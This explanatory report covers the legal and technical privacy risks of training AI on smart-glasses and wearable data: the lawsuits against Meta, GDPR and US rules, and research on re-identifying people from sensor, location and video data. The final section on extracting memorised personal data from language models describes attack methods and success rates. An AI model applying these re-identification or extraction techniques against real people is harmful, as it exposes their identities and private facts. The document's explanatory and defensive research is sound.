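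Over 70 users of Meta's smart glasses sued in September, alleging that the glasses captured intimate or sensitive footage of them and that Meta exposed it to paid reviewers abroad, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026). That month, Sellers (2026) described a 230-page complaint that combines wiretap and product defect claims in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*. Sellers adds that insurers are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI, so companies may have to pay more of such claims themselves.

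In October another user filed a proposed class action in California, alleging that his glasses recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the trigger words (Law360, *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*). If he can prove this, his case would resemble the ones that Apple and Google settled.

A Meta spokesperson told Hong, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them." In a statement that Fortune (2026) printed in March, Meta said that its privacy policy discloses the review by contractors and that it filters the data first. The two sides therefore agree that people looked at some of the pictures, but they dispute whether Meta told its customers clearly enough, whether the filtering worked and whether any of this broke the law. The suits are at an early stage, and no judge or jury has found that Meta did what the plaintiffs allege.

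Meta's most promising defence against people who wear its glasses is that they accepted its terms. In September 2026, a California federal judge dismissed a different voiceprint suit because the plaintiff, when he opened his account, had agreed to let Meta use his personal data, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. Buyers of the glasses also need a Meta account, so the company can make the same argument against them.

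That defence is weaker against false-advertising claims. Federal judges in California have held that shoppers need not check the small print to correct a misleading claim on the front of a package. The buyers can argue that "controlled by you" was such a claim. Meta can answer that "designed for privacy" is too vague to mislead anyone. If the buyers won on advertising alone, Meta could change its slogans and keep training, as long as its terms allowed it.

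Bystanders never accepted any terms, so their claims threaten data collection more directly. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg asks whose privacy Meta's slogans promised to protect, since the people in front of the camera were not its customers. But bystanders who never saw an advertisement can't easily claim that it misled them, and the recording laws may not apply if their voices were too faint or the place was too public.

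Bystanders suing Meta would also have to show that it holds their data. The Samsung users failed to show the equivalent in their case. A man who once walked past someone wearing Meta's Ray-Ban glasses has no way to check. His lawyers would need a court to order Meta to search its records, and they would first have to persuade a judge that the records probably include him.

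## What do European law and regulators require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people the right to ask a company whether it holds their data. A man in Europe who suspects that a stranger's Meta glasses have filmed him can therefore ask Meta whether it has his picture, without suing anyone. This may not help him much, because the law does not require a company to collect extra information, such as a scan of his face, just to work out whose data it has. The GDPR's rules that apply before anyone makes a request are more useful.

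European data protection law covers any information about an identifiable person, including a photograph of a face or a pulse record linked to an account. This makes it much broader than Illinois's law, which covers a list of bodily measurements. The largest fine is 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would be about $8 billion.

### What a company needs before it trains

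The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. Two of them could realistically cover AI training, and one of those is consent. European regulators doubt that workers can freely agree to something their employer asks for, so a factory that put cameras on its staff, as some in India do, would struggle to rely on consent in Europe.

The other legal basis is "legitimate interests", which requires no permission. The company has to show that it has a lawful interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the interests of the people in the data do not outweigh its own. It can reuse data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person consents or a law allows it. For example, a company may analyse a picture to tell the wearer what a sign means, but it does not need to train a model on the picture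 to do that.

The GDPR bans the use of health data, and the use of biometric data to identify someone, unless one of ten exceptions applies. A company's legitimate interests are not among them, so a watch maker must mostly rely on explicit consent or national rules on scientific research.

The ban also covers some data that reveals sensitive facts only indirectly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of private interests online. The declarations did not mention anyone's sexuality, but readers could work it out from the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact has the same protection as the fact itself.

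Read literally, that ruling would cover much of the data that wearables collect. SensorFM can estimate from pulse and movement whether someone takes medication for depression, so a fitness record could count as health data. First-person video might show a stranger entering a clinic or a mosque. In earlier guidelines on security cameras, European regulators said that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically sensitive, and that the operator's use of it matters. If that view survives, a robot developer who uses footage only to study hands could avoid the ban, while a company training a model to predict illness could not. The Court of Justice has not yet settled the point for AI training.

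When a company relies on legitimate interests to use people's data, they can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh their interests. They can also have data erased if they withdraw consent, if their objection succeeds or if the company had no legal basis for using it. An objection made before training keeps the recording out of the model, but after training the developer faces the problem of removing the recording's influence.

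### When the wearer is responsible too

The GDPR does not apply to people who process personal data for purely personal or household activities. František Ryneš, a Czech man whose family had been attacked several times, mounted a camera on his house. It filmed his entrance, the public path outside and the door of the house opposite, and recorded two people breaking his window. One of the suspects complained about the filming. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that the household exemption did not cover the camera because it filmed public space, although Ryneš could still argue that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his home.

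Glasses film public space whenever their owner uses the camera in the street. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators agree common positions, still treats some uses as exempt in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October. Wearers remain exempt if they share a clip only with a friend or use the glasses for translation in a private setting, but not if they post the clip on a public account or wear the glasses for work.

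The exemption protects only the wearer. If a company analyses a camera image to answer a question about the surroundings, the EDPB considers it a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use the data. The company must then inform bystanders and cannot leave that to its customers.

Hamburg's data protection authority took a stricter view in a 10 September report on the 2023 Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Meta trains on Europeans' conversations with its assistant unless they opt out. According to the trade site PPC Land (2026), the authority concluded that wearers who don't opt out lose the household exemption, because their recordings then serve a company's separate purpose. In its view, the wearer and Meta become jointly responsible, and both need a legal basis for using bystanders' data.

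The authority found that neither consent nor legitimate interests would normally be a valid legal basis for the training. Bystanders cannot consent to training they don't know about. Legitimate interests fail the balancing test because bystanders have no relationship with Meta, cannot object in advance and cannot undo the training. The authority made a possible exception, judged case by case, for some uses of the assistant by blind and visually impaired wearers, because they may need it to get around.

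Meta's best precedent is a May 2025 ruling by the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, which let it train on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users on the basis of legitimate interests. Hamburg's authority responded that those users had accounts, could opt out and had chosen to publish the posts, whereas a person in a café has done none of this. The difference is smaller for photographs, because public posts also show people without accounts, as the pictures from Clayton Zellmer's friends did. But someone chose to publish those pictures, and most wearers who ask their glasses a question don't intend to publish a picture.

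### Records without names

Companies often replace names with codes and keep the key separately, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice considered when such records are still personal data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on its handling of the case. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes, but did not share the key. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor found that the board should have told the people who commented that Deloitte would receive their data.

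The court held that the same record can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The comments were still personal data for the board, which had the key. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it had reasonable means of identifying the commenters. The board had to tell commenters who would receive their data when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them.

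A watch maker that keeps the key must therefore follow the GDPR, but a laboratory that receives the coded records may fall outside it if the laboratory cannot identify anyone. Preventing identification is harder with ten weeks of someone's sleep and movement data than with a comment about a bank. The ruling also matters for paid capture, where footage often passes through several companies. A collector subject to the GDPR must tell contributors who will receive the footage, or at least what kinds of company will.

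### Models that contain personal data

In December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator, the EDPB applied a similar test to trained models. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant both that someone could extract data about the people in the training set and that ordinary questions could produce such data, whether or not the user wanted it. Regulators must consider every method of obtaining the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to produce data about a particular person, such as one that imitates an individual's voice, cannot be anonymous.

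Hamburg's authority had argued a few months earlier that a stored language model contains no personal data because it keeps only statistical relations between fragments of text. In its report on the glasses, the authority cites the EDPB's opinion when warning that bystanders' data could become embedded in a model and resurface later.

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to anyone who uses it, and a company that adopts another developer's model should check how the developer trained it. Regulators can order the developer to delete unlawfully used data and, in serious cases, the model itself. But if the developer makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers its later use, even if the training broke the law. This gives developers a good reason to keep models from memorising personal data, but a company could also pay a fine for unlawful collection and keep the model.

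### The plan to ease AI training

The EU is considering changes to these rules in the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new article would allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. Many already do so, and the article would settle the dispute over whether they may.

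The Commission had paired this change with an unconditional right to object. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that the Council removed that right, so a company could still refuse an objection if it had strong enough grounds. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that people would have to justify their objections while companies carried on training. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also kept the GDPR's current definition of personal data. None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council.

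The new article would be of limited help to Meta, because a company relying on legitimate interests must still weigh them against those of bystanders, and Hamburg's authority thinks Meta fails that test. A change to the rules on sensitive data could matter more, because first-person video almost always contains such data. An early draft described by Biometric Update would have excused developers from the ban on processing it where the ban disproportionately hindered AI development, provided they could detect and remove the sensitive data.

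### Pressure on the glasses

European regulators have focused mostly on whether people can tell that smart glasses are recording. In a 2025 case about body cameras worn by Swedish ticket inspectors, the Court of Justice required the operator to give people the essential facts at the moment of filming. Hamburg's testers found the light on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses practically invisible in sunlight. Wearers of the 2023 model could start a video, then cover the light and keep filming. In a study by HateAid, a German campaign group, 61 per cent of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, has called for signals that are hard to ignore, such as bright lights or sounds.

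Soares lists these steps, all from 2026.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| August | HateAid | Filed a criminal complaint seeking a German sales ban on one Ray-Ban Meta model |
| 2 September | Hamburg's parliament | Called for a ban on smart glasses on public transport and in swimming pools |
| 19 November | Dutch data protection authority | Recommended that shoppers hold off buying camera glasses with AI for everyday wear |
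| 24 November | German consumer federation | Sued Ray-Ban and began proceedings against Meta over advertising |
| 26 November | Dutch campaign and consumer groups | Asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses |

The Amsterdam case matters most for training, because the groups also want the court to stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by 24 December. None of the steps in the table requires Meta to change anything yet. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, has said she is confident in the existing rules.

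### American rules on health and neural data

The US federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. It usually doesn't cover data from wearables because its coverage depends on who holds the data. HIPAA protects the readings from a heart monitor that a hospital gives a patient, but if the same person buys a watch in a shop, the maker can hold identical readings without being subject to the law.

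Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, fills part of this gap. It covers body measurements and health facts that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, so in that respect it resembles the EU court's 2022 ruling. A company needs consent to collect more data than the customer's chosen product requires, separate consent to share it and a signed authorisation to sell it. Collecting data to train a general health model probably goes beyond what a step counter requires. But the Act exempts properly de-identified data and does not protect people in their role as employees, so it would not help a worker wearing a camera in a factory.

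Four states have also added rules for neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system.

| State | Which nerves | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Brain, spinal cord and the rest of the body | Only if a company uses the data, or intends to, for identification |
| California | Brain, spinal cord and the rest of the body | Excludes data inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | Brain, spinal cord and the rest of the body | Excludes downstream effects such as breathing rate |
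| Connecticut | Brain and spinal cord only | Excludes nerves in the arms and hands |

Ordinary pulse and sleep records almost certainly fall outside all four. Skin conductance is less clear, because nerves control the sweat glands but the sensor measures the skin. The wristband that controls Meta's display glasses picks up electrical signals at the wrist, so the argument that it is covered is stronger in California than in Connecticut.

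### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without any special privacy law. Its settlements include the clearest American examples of companies having to destroy AI models because of how they got the data.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. Only users in the EU and three US states, including Illinois, had that choice. For everyone else it was on by default, and they could not turn it off until 2019. The company also used customers' photos to build face recognition that it sold to other businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face measurements it had taken without consent, and the models it had developed with users' photos.

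Ring, Amazon's doorbell and home camera company, let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and used videos to train its software without proper consent. One employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. In 2023 Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete the models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. The facts resemble the allegations about Meta and Sama, though Ring's cameras were in fixed places.

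The Alexa settlement, from the same week, was larger but did not require Amazon to destroy Alexa's speech models. Amazon paid $25 million over claims that it had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. It also had to delete certain recordings and stop using data to create or improve products once people had asked for that data to be deleted.

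Deleting a whole model avoids the difficulty of removing one person's influence from it. Retraining a small face recognition system is affordable, but retraining a large model built from many sources would cost far more, so regulators may hesitate to order the deletion of a general model when glasses footage was a tiny share of its training data. These settlements bind only the companies that signed them. Under its own 2019 settlement, Meta paid $5 billion and must get express consent before using face recognition on users, according to Gizmodo (2026). In February 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged the FTC to act against Meta's reported plan to add face recognition to its glasses.

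### The senators' letter

On 29 October 2026 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the glasses. *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) reports that they accept that someone may review a picture to provide a service the person in it knowingly requested, but object to "exposing unsuspecting individuals’ intimate moments to strangers for AI training". They also argue that most bystanders inherently cannot have consented, and that keeping intimate pictures for training leaves more time for someone to misuse them.

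The senators asked which pictures Meta uses for training, what prevents the glasses from capturing and processing intimate images without consent, and whether people can have their biometric and other data deleted. They also want to know whether Meta examined the human rights risks before it released the glasses (Yildirim, 2026, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*). They gave the company until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

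Meta does not appear to have replied publicly. Wyden and Markey are in the Senate minority and cannot on their own force Meta to answer. Bystanders would learn from a full reply which pictures Meta has trained on and whether it can find and delete the ones that show them. They cannot easily get this information through the GDPR or an American lawsuit.

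## Can people be identified from "de-identified" sensor data?

Several of these laws, including the GDPR and Washington's health privacy act, protect a record only while somebody can tell whose it is. HIPAA lets the holder of a health record de-identify it by removing 18 kinds of information, such as names and phone numbers. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke et al., 2025) explains that researchers have not traditionally counted heart recordings or fitness-tracker data as identifying, so these usually stay in the record. Other researchers have tested whether they can still identify people from the remaining data, using data from wrist sensors, headsets, phones and cameras.

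### How the attack works

To identify someone in a collection of unnamed recordings, an attacker takes similar data from a person whose name they know and looks for the recording that best matches it. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical health care provider that shares unnamed records from a weight-loss programme, including each patient's medical history and activity data. The recipient is an employer that already has names and activity data for some of the same people, because its staff wear activity trackers in return for cheaper health insurance. If the employer can match the two sets, it learns those employees' medical histories.

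Software compares recordings by reducing each one to a list of numbers, then ranks the candidates by how closely their recordings resemble the sample. Top-1 accuracy is the share of attempts in which the right person ranks first, and top-5 accuracy is the share in which the right person ranks among the first five. In a group of 1,000, random guessing would score 0.1 per cent for top-1 and 0.5 per cent for top-5.

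Most experiments use a closed group, in which the right person is always among the candidates and the software only has to choose the closest match. A real attacker often does not know whether the person is in the collection, so the software must also detect when nobody matches. If it wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000, a search through five million records would return about 500 wrong people, along with the right one if that person is there.

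Matching two recordings to the same person does not reveal a name if neither recording has one. Hallaj and colleagues call the discovery of such a unique pattern "pseudo-reidentification". They think outsiders are unlikely to go on to identify the person, because usually only the study's investigators have the list of names. But linking either recording to a named record would identify the person.

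### How much information it takes

Information theory gives a way to measure the attacker's task. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. To single out one person among $N$, the attacker needs

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 N$$

| Crowd | People | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| A small company | 100 | 6.6 |
| A large health study | 15,000 | 13.9 |
| SensorFM's participants | 5 million | 22.3 |
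| The United States | 340 million | 28.3 |
| The world | 8 billion | 32.9 |

The number of bits needed to identify someone grows slowly with the size of the population. The world has over 500,000 times as many people as the health study, but finding one of them takes only 19 more bits. A person's sex supplies about one bit and the year of birth about six. Facts that overlap supply fewer bits together than the sum of what each supplies alone. Height and arm length overlap, for example, because tall people tend to have long arms.

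Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye calculate in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any dataset. Their method estimates how likely a match is to be the right person, even when the dataset covers only part of the population. A combination of facts that only one person in the country has will identify that person in a sample of any size, although companies sometimes argue that a match in a small sample could always be somebody else.

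### Recognising people by how they move

In a 1977 experiment, people recognised their friends 38 per cent of the time from only the motion of eight points on the body. Virtual-reality headsets track just three points, the head and both hands, but record them 60 to 144 times a second. By 2020, researchers could identify a person among 511 laboratory volunteers with 95 per cent accuracy from five minutes of this data.

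Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) extended the test to 55,541 people in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion*. They used recordings that players of Beat Saber, a game in which people slice flying blocks in time to music, had uploaded to a public leaderboard. The software learned from five minutes of each person's play and was then tested on a different session, almost always from another day. Its first guess was correct 48 per cent of the time with two seconds of movement, 73 per cent with ten seconds and 94 per cent with 100 seconds.

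Eight of the most useful measurements were stand-ins for height and arm length. Together they supplied about 12 bits of information, enough to tell some 4,000 people apart, but 12 bits would leave about two million candidates among 8 billion people. Most of the remaining information came from the way people moved. Players with 100 or more recordings moved so consistently that the software identified over 99.5 per cent of them.

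The game made identification easier because the software could compare how different people hit the same kind of block. Nair and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to other activities.

A watch records much less about the body, and people rarely all do the same task in daily life. Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025) tested this harder case in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*. The American health survey NHANES had asked roughly 16,000 people to wear a motion sensor on the wrist for a week. Nobody had noted when they were walking, so the researchers first used software to find stretches of walking and then took three minutes of walking from each person.

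For each second of walking, the researchers paired every reading with the ones 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 seconds earlier and counted how often each combination of strengths occurred. The resulting 432 numbers describe the rhythm and force of a person's step. A separate formula for each participant then estimated whether each second was theirs.

| People in the group | Top-1 accuracy, test data mixed with training data from the same days | Top-1 accuracy, test data from a later day |
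|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 28% |
| 500 | 50% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 11% |
| Everyone with enough walking (13,367 and 10,770), improved formulas | 34% | 5.2% |

The basic method failed in the full group, partly because each person's formula was fitted to thousands of seconds of other people's data for every second of their own. The improved versions corrected for this imbalance. When the test data came from the same days as the training data, the right person was among the top 1 per cent of candidates (about 134 people) 96 per cent of the time.

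The right-hand column is closer to a real attack, because an attacker's named sample will normally have been recorded at a different time from the de-identified data. An accuracy of 5.2 per cent means about 560 correct identifications for every one that guessing would produce. The researchers suggest that mood, tiredness and the way the sensor sits on the wrist change a person's recorded walk from day to day.

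Using 30 minutes of walking from each person instead of three raised later-day accuracy from 28 to 59 per cent among 100 people. With 30 minutes each from 1,541 people, accuracy was 27 per cent. The attack also needs little computing power. Koffman and colleagues estimate that once software has found the walking, a standard computer could do the rest for 15,000 people in 21 hours.

### Summaries and ordinary facts

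Na and colleagues used the 2003–2004 round of the same survey, in which people wore a sensor on the hip, and added up each person's activity in 20-minute blocks. They trained software on data from Monday to Wednesday, and it then correctly matched 94.9 per cent of the 4,720 adults to their data from Thursday and Friday. The test assumed that the attacker also knew each person's age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States, so it does not show that activity patterns alone identify nearly everyone.

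| What the attacker knows | Adults correctly matched |
|---|---|
| Activity alone | 5.9% |
| Activity, age and sex | 32.0% |
| Six demographic facts alone | 81.2% |
| Activity and six demographic facts | 94.9% |

The six facts alone identified most of the adults, failing for 18.8 per cent. Adding activity data cut the failures by nearly three-quarters, to 5.1 per cent. Activity data alone identified about 280 people, where guessing would have identified one.

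A 2023 systematic review by Chikwetu and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* reported more alarming results. The 72 studies it covered typically identified people 86 to 100 per cent of the time, some from a few seconds of recording. The review included signals that few people think of as identifying, such as the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In a 2025 review of similar work, Hallaj and colleagues reported accuracies of 75 to 100 per cent for electrocardiograms and up to 86 per cent for continuous glucose monitors.

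These rates come mostly from tests of a smaller and easier version of the problem. Some of the studies in the 2023 review tested authentication, which only checks whether a recording belongs to one claimed person. Before Koffman's study, researchers who used wrist sensors to identify people by their walk had worked with at most 175 people, in controlled or partly controlled settings. The high rates are believable for a family, a ward or a small company, but they are weak evidence of how well identification would work in a database of millions.

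### Routines, places and what the camera sees

Behaviour can identify people without body measurements. In *Beyond Screen Time*, Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) studied logs of when people opened certain apps on their phones. They split each person's log into an earlier and a later half and tried to match the halves.

| Group | People | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-1 by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
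| Danish teenagers | 243 | 22.2% | 39.5% | 0.4% |
| German teenagers and young adults | 262 | 21.8% | 42.0% | 0.4% |
| Users worldwide | 1,467 | 15.3% | 29.9% | 0.07% |

Matching people on times alone, without the names of the apps, still succeeded in 8 to 19 per cent of cases. The worldwide group may have been slightly easier to match this way than a group of neighbours would be, because its logs used a single standard clock, so the times showed roughly which time zone each person lived in. One of the researchers' institutions had decided that the German study needed no formal ethics vote, reasoning that the data could not identify anyone.

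Location data is far more revealing. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each giving a rough location and the hour, were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Later results have varied. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015), four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people in Shenzhen, China, and adding more points raised the figure only to about 80 per cent.

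Critics argued that people would be harder to single out in much larger datasets. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021) addresses this objection by estimating that four points would single out 93 per cent of people in a dataset of 60 million, and certainly no fewer than 22 per cent. The United Nations' centre for humanitarian data treats 5 per cent as the highest acceptable risk. These location studies measure how many people have a unique pattern, which shows what an attacker with the right four points could do but not how easily anyone could get them.

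First-person video does not usually show the wearer's face, but the camera moves with the wearer's head, and that movement can identify them. In 2016 Yedid Hoshen and Shmuel Peleg identified wearers more than 90 per cent of the time from a few seconds of footage filmed while they walked, compared with 3 per cent for guessing. Daksh Thapar and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2020. They also tested whether their system could tell if two videos came from the same person, using wearers it had not been trained on. When set to accept strangers at the same rate as it rejected true matches, it made each error about 14 per cent of the time. At that setting, a search of 1,000 strangers' videos would produce about 140 false matches.

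Most attackers could identify people more easily from the content of the recordings. An hour of first-person video at home may show an addressed envelope, the wearer's reflection in a mirror or a family photograph, and the audio may include someone calling the wearer by name. Removing account details does not remove any of this information, which identifies other members of the household as well as the wearer.

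### What stands in an attacker's way

The best protection for people in movement and pulse datasets is that an attacker needs a sample already linked to a person's name. Few outsiders hold three minutes of raw wrist data from a particular person, but employers and insurers that run wellness schemes may hold summaries, and the Beat Saber players had published their movements themselves. Photographs can also provide the link to a name. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* (2024) describes how photographs of celebrities getting into New York taxis, with the cabs' identification numbers visible, made it possible to trace their journeys in supposedly anonymous taxi records. For location data, knowing someone's addresses may be enough. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* (2015) cites a study in which the two phone masts a person used most, probably those near home and work, would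 identify up to 35 per cent of a network's users to an attacker who knew those addresses.

Accuracy also falls in larger crowds and over time, as Koffman's results show. But an attacker can often narrow the crowd first using other facts about the person. Each fact that halves the crowd reduces the information needed from the sensor data by one bit, and health datasets usually include several such facts because researchers need them. Google's five million participants gave their age, sex and weight. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes phone and Fitbit data from 282 students at one Korean university, released with demographic details and personality scores. Someone who knew that a friend had taken part would need only about eight bits of information to find that friend's record.

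Time is a harder obstacle for an attacker to overcome. The studies of walking, activity and app use cover days or months, but bodies and habits change over years. A company that keeps collecting data can update its reference samples, but an outsider with one old recording cannot.

The remaining objection is that companies keep averages rather than raw signals. SensorFM's minute-by-minute data doesn't record individual steps, so the walking attack would fail on it. Na's result suggests that a few days of activity totals reveal little by themselves. However, the SensorFM records contain 34 measurements, including sleep and resting pulse, and none of the experiments described above tested whether people can be matched on such varied records.

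Apple's behaviour model is a reason to expect that long records of averages would identify people fairly well. It was trained to tell from hourly averages which weeks belonged to the same person, which is the task an attacker faces. It could learn this only to the extent that each person's weeks are distinctive.

### What protection costs

The simplest defence is to combine readings over longer periods. In Na's test, replacing 20-minute blocks with whole-day totals cut the match rate from activity alone from 5.9 to 0.2 per cent, but an attacker who knew the six demographic facts still matched 87 per cent of adults. Researchers also lose a lot of information, because a daily total doesn't show sleep, daily rhythm or how the pulse responds to exercise. Even averaging by the minute hides the rapid movements that helped Xu and colleagues' models to predict disease.

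Na and colleagues recommend combining data from many people in different demographic groups. This protects individuals better and works for public health tables, but pretraining a model on the combined data would be pointless. A model learns how heart rate follows activity from individual days, and the average of a thousand people's days is nearly flat.

Location can be hidden with less loss of useful information. In *From Coordinates to Context*, Phan and Le (2025) replaced the phone coordinates of 48 American students with the time each spent in seven kinds of place, such as home, school and shops. They then tried to re-identify the students as an attacker would, using varying amounts of earlier data about each one.

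| Data | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily summaries of coordinates | 57–73% | 82–92% |
| Time in seven kinds of place | 15–25% | 38–52% |

Guessing would have a top-1 accuracy of 2 per cent, so the students were far from anonymous. The researchers wanted to predict stress, and protecting the data reduced their accuracy only slightly. Their best model was right 67 per cent of the time with the protected data and 68 per cent with a fuller set of features that also included the number of places visited and class schedules.

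The protection was weaker in a second test, on 83 people in Beijing, where replacing coordinates with the seven place categories reduced top-1 accuracy only from 51–63 per cent to 36–47 per cent. The two- to threefold improvement that Phan and Le describe is relative to detailed map labels, with which the attacker identified 96–99 per cent of people, so replacing coordinates with those labels would have made people easier to identify. The test also understates the risk from coordinates, because the researchers' attacker used only daily summaries such as average latitude, whereas a real attacker could look up where the phone spent the night.

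Synthetic data can offer a stronger guarantee. A program learns the statistical patterns in the real records and generates artificial records with the same patterns. If the program also satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result, the protection holds whatever else the attacker knows. A number called ε sets this limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy but also more noise.

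Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aim High, Stay Private* on data from a University of Vermont study in which about 600 first-year students wore Oura rings and answered weekly surveys. They first attacked the original data, using only the week, the stress score and the approximate hours of sleep to link four rows of ring data to rows in the separate survey file. Four is a small number, but a room-mate might know all three of those facts.

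They then generated synthetic versions and repeated two earlier analyses on them. One had found that students who slept longer than usual reported less stress. The other predicted stress from survey answers, with accuracy measured by $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Data | Change in stress score for one extra hour of sleep | Accuracy of stress prediction ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | −0.90 | 0.71 |
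| Synthetic, ε = 20 | −0.94 | 0.64 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5 | −0.32 | 0.68 |
| Synthetic, ε = 1 | +0.13 | 0.39 |

The researchers recommend an ε of 5 as a good balance for this dataset. At that setting the survey predictions were almost unaffected, but the link between sleep and stress shrank to about a third of its real size. At an ε of 1 the link reversed, so that longer sleep went with more stress in the synthetic data.

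Ghasemizade and colleagues tested the synthetic data's resistance to attack at an ε of 10, on eight records. The attacker did little better than guessing, but the team did not try more sophisticated attacks. The method handles only numbers in tables and has trouble preserving patterns that involve many columns. A foundation model is supposed to find those patterns, so synthetic ring data would be a poor substitute for the original in pretraining. No comparable method exists for video recorded in people's homes.

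Organisations that need the real signals can restrict who sees them instead. Some ask researchers to apply and sign an agreement. Others let approved researchers analyse the data inside a secure system, called an enclave, without taking a copy out. Hallaj and colleagues point out that the committees that review applications can be slow and that people without a trusted institution behind them may not get access. Enclaves also protect people only from outsiders. The company that sold the watch normally has a customer account for every record and can match the two directly unless it has destroyed the link.

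## What would a model trained on this data know about a person?

A company may keep the recordings in a secure system but release a model trained on them. People worry that such a model would "know" them, which can mean three things. The parameters may store particular facts from someone's recordings, such as a phone number. The model may have learned from millions of people how to estimate age or illness from a pulse record, and can then do so for anyone. Or an assistant may keep a user's records and read them when it answers a question. A safeguard against one of these often has no effect on the other two.

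### Facts stored in the parameters

According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model has memorised a sequence from its training data if its parameters encode that sequence and give it a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output the sequence. In the usual test, researchers give a model 50 tokens of a text it trained on and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

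Some models have memorised very long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two whole novels almost verbatim from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including George Orwell's *1984*. Unlike most private facts, though, famous novels exist online in many copies.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how much repetition in the training data it takes for a model to reproduce a secret, in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four small language models on 75,000 ordinary examples and 800 secrets, which were email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the words that preceded a secret and checked whether it produced the secret. In one series with Google's Gemma-2-2B, they used the same 50 secrets at every level of repetition.

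| Times each secret appeared | Secrets the model reproduced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

Other models needed more repetition. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of the secrets that had appeared ten times, but 62 per cent of those that had appeared 50 times.

A continuous recording of one person often repeats private facts. People read out their phone number to couriers and receptionists, they use their children's names every day, and their front door appears in every morning's video. Developers commonly remove duplicates before training, but often only exact copies, which *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) argues is not enough. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that near-copies also account for some memorisation. Videos of the same front door never match exactly, so a filter for exact copies would keep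 them all.

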